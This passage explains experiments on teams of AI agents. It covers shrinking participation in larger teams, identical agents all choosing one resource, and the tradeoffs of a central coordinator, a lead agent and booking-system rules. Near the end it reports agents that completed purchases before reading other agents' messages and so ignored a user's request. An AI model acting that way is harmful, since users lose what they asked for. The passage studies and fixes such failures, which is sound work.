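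Larger teams often had fewer active agents. In teams sharing a computing budget, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% with four agents to 10% with sixteen. Direct messages didn't always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81.0% of the time without them and 69.5% with them, although agents in both arrangements could read shared notes about patients.

Identical agents can also crowd onto the same resource. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine agents with the same instructions chose between two resources without seeing each other's choices. In all 24 runs of one test with Claude Haiku, every agent chose the same resource after learning that it worked. Six jobs succeeded and the other resource went unused, though the group could have completed eight jobs by splitting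 up between the two. A coordinator could have assigned the agents to different resources.

A coordinator has drawbacks too. It needs to see every user's request, which may be unacceptable when requests contain medical or commercial secrets, and if it fails, everyone is affected at once. A backup coordinator on another model family could reduce the second problem. Alternatively, the organisation could keep separate agents and fix the way they work together. When Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent and told it to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator at sharing a computing budget. In the clinic, clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised Opus 5 teams' success from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator's success rate was 84.3%, though it might also have improved with better instructions.

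These repairs are easiest when one organisation controls all the agents. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation loses that control when its agents deal with those of other organisations. A clinic can't appoint a lead for its patients' personal assistants, but it can set the rules of its own booking system. Paliskara and colleagues tested such a rule for shared orders and bookings, where agents often completed a purchase before reading messages from the others. The rule blocked the purchase until the agent had read its messages. In reruns of cases where Opus 5 teams had ignored a user's request, the teams honoured it 73.1% of the time with the rule and 45.5% without it.
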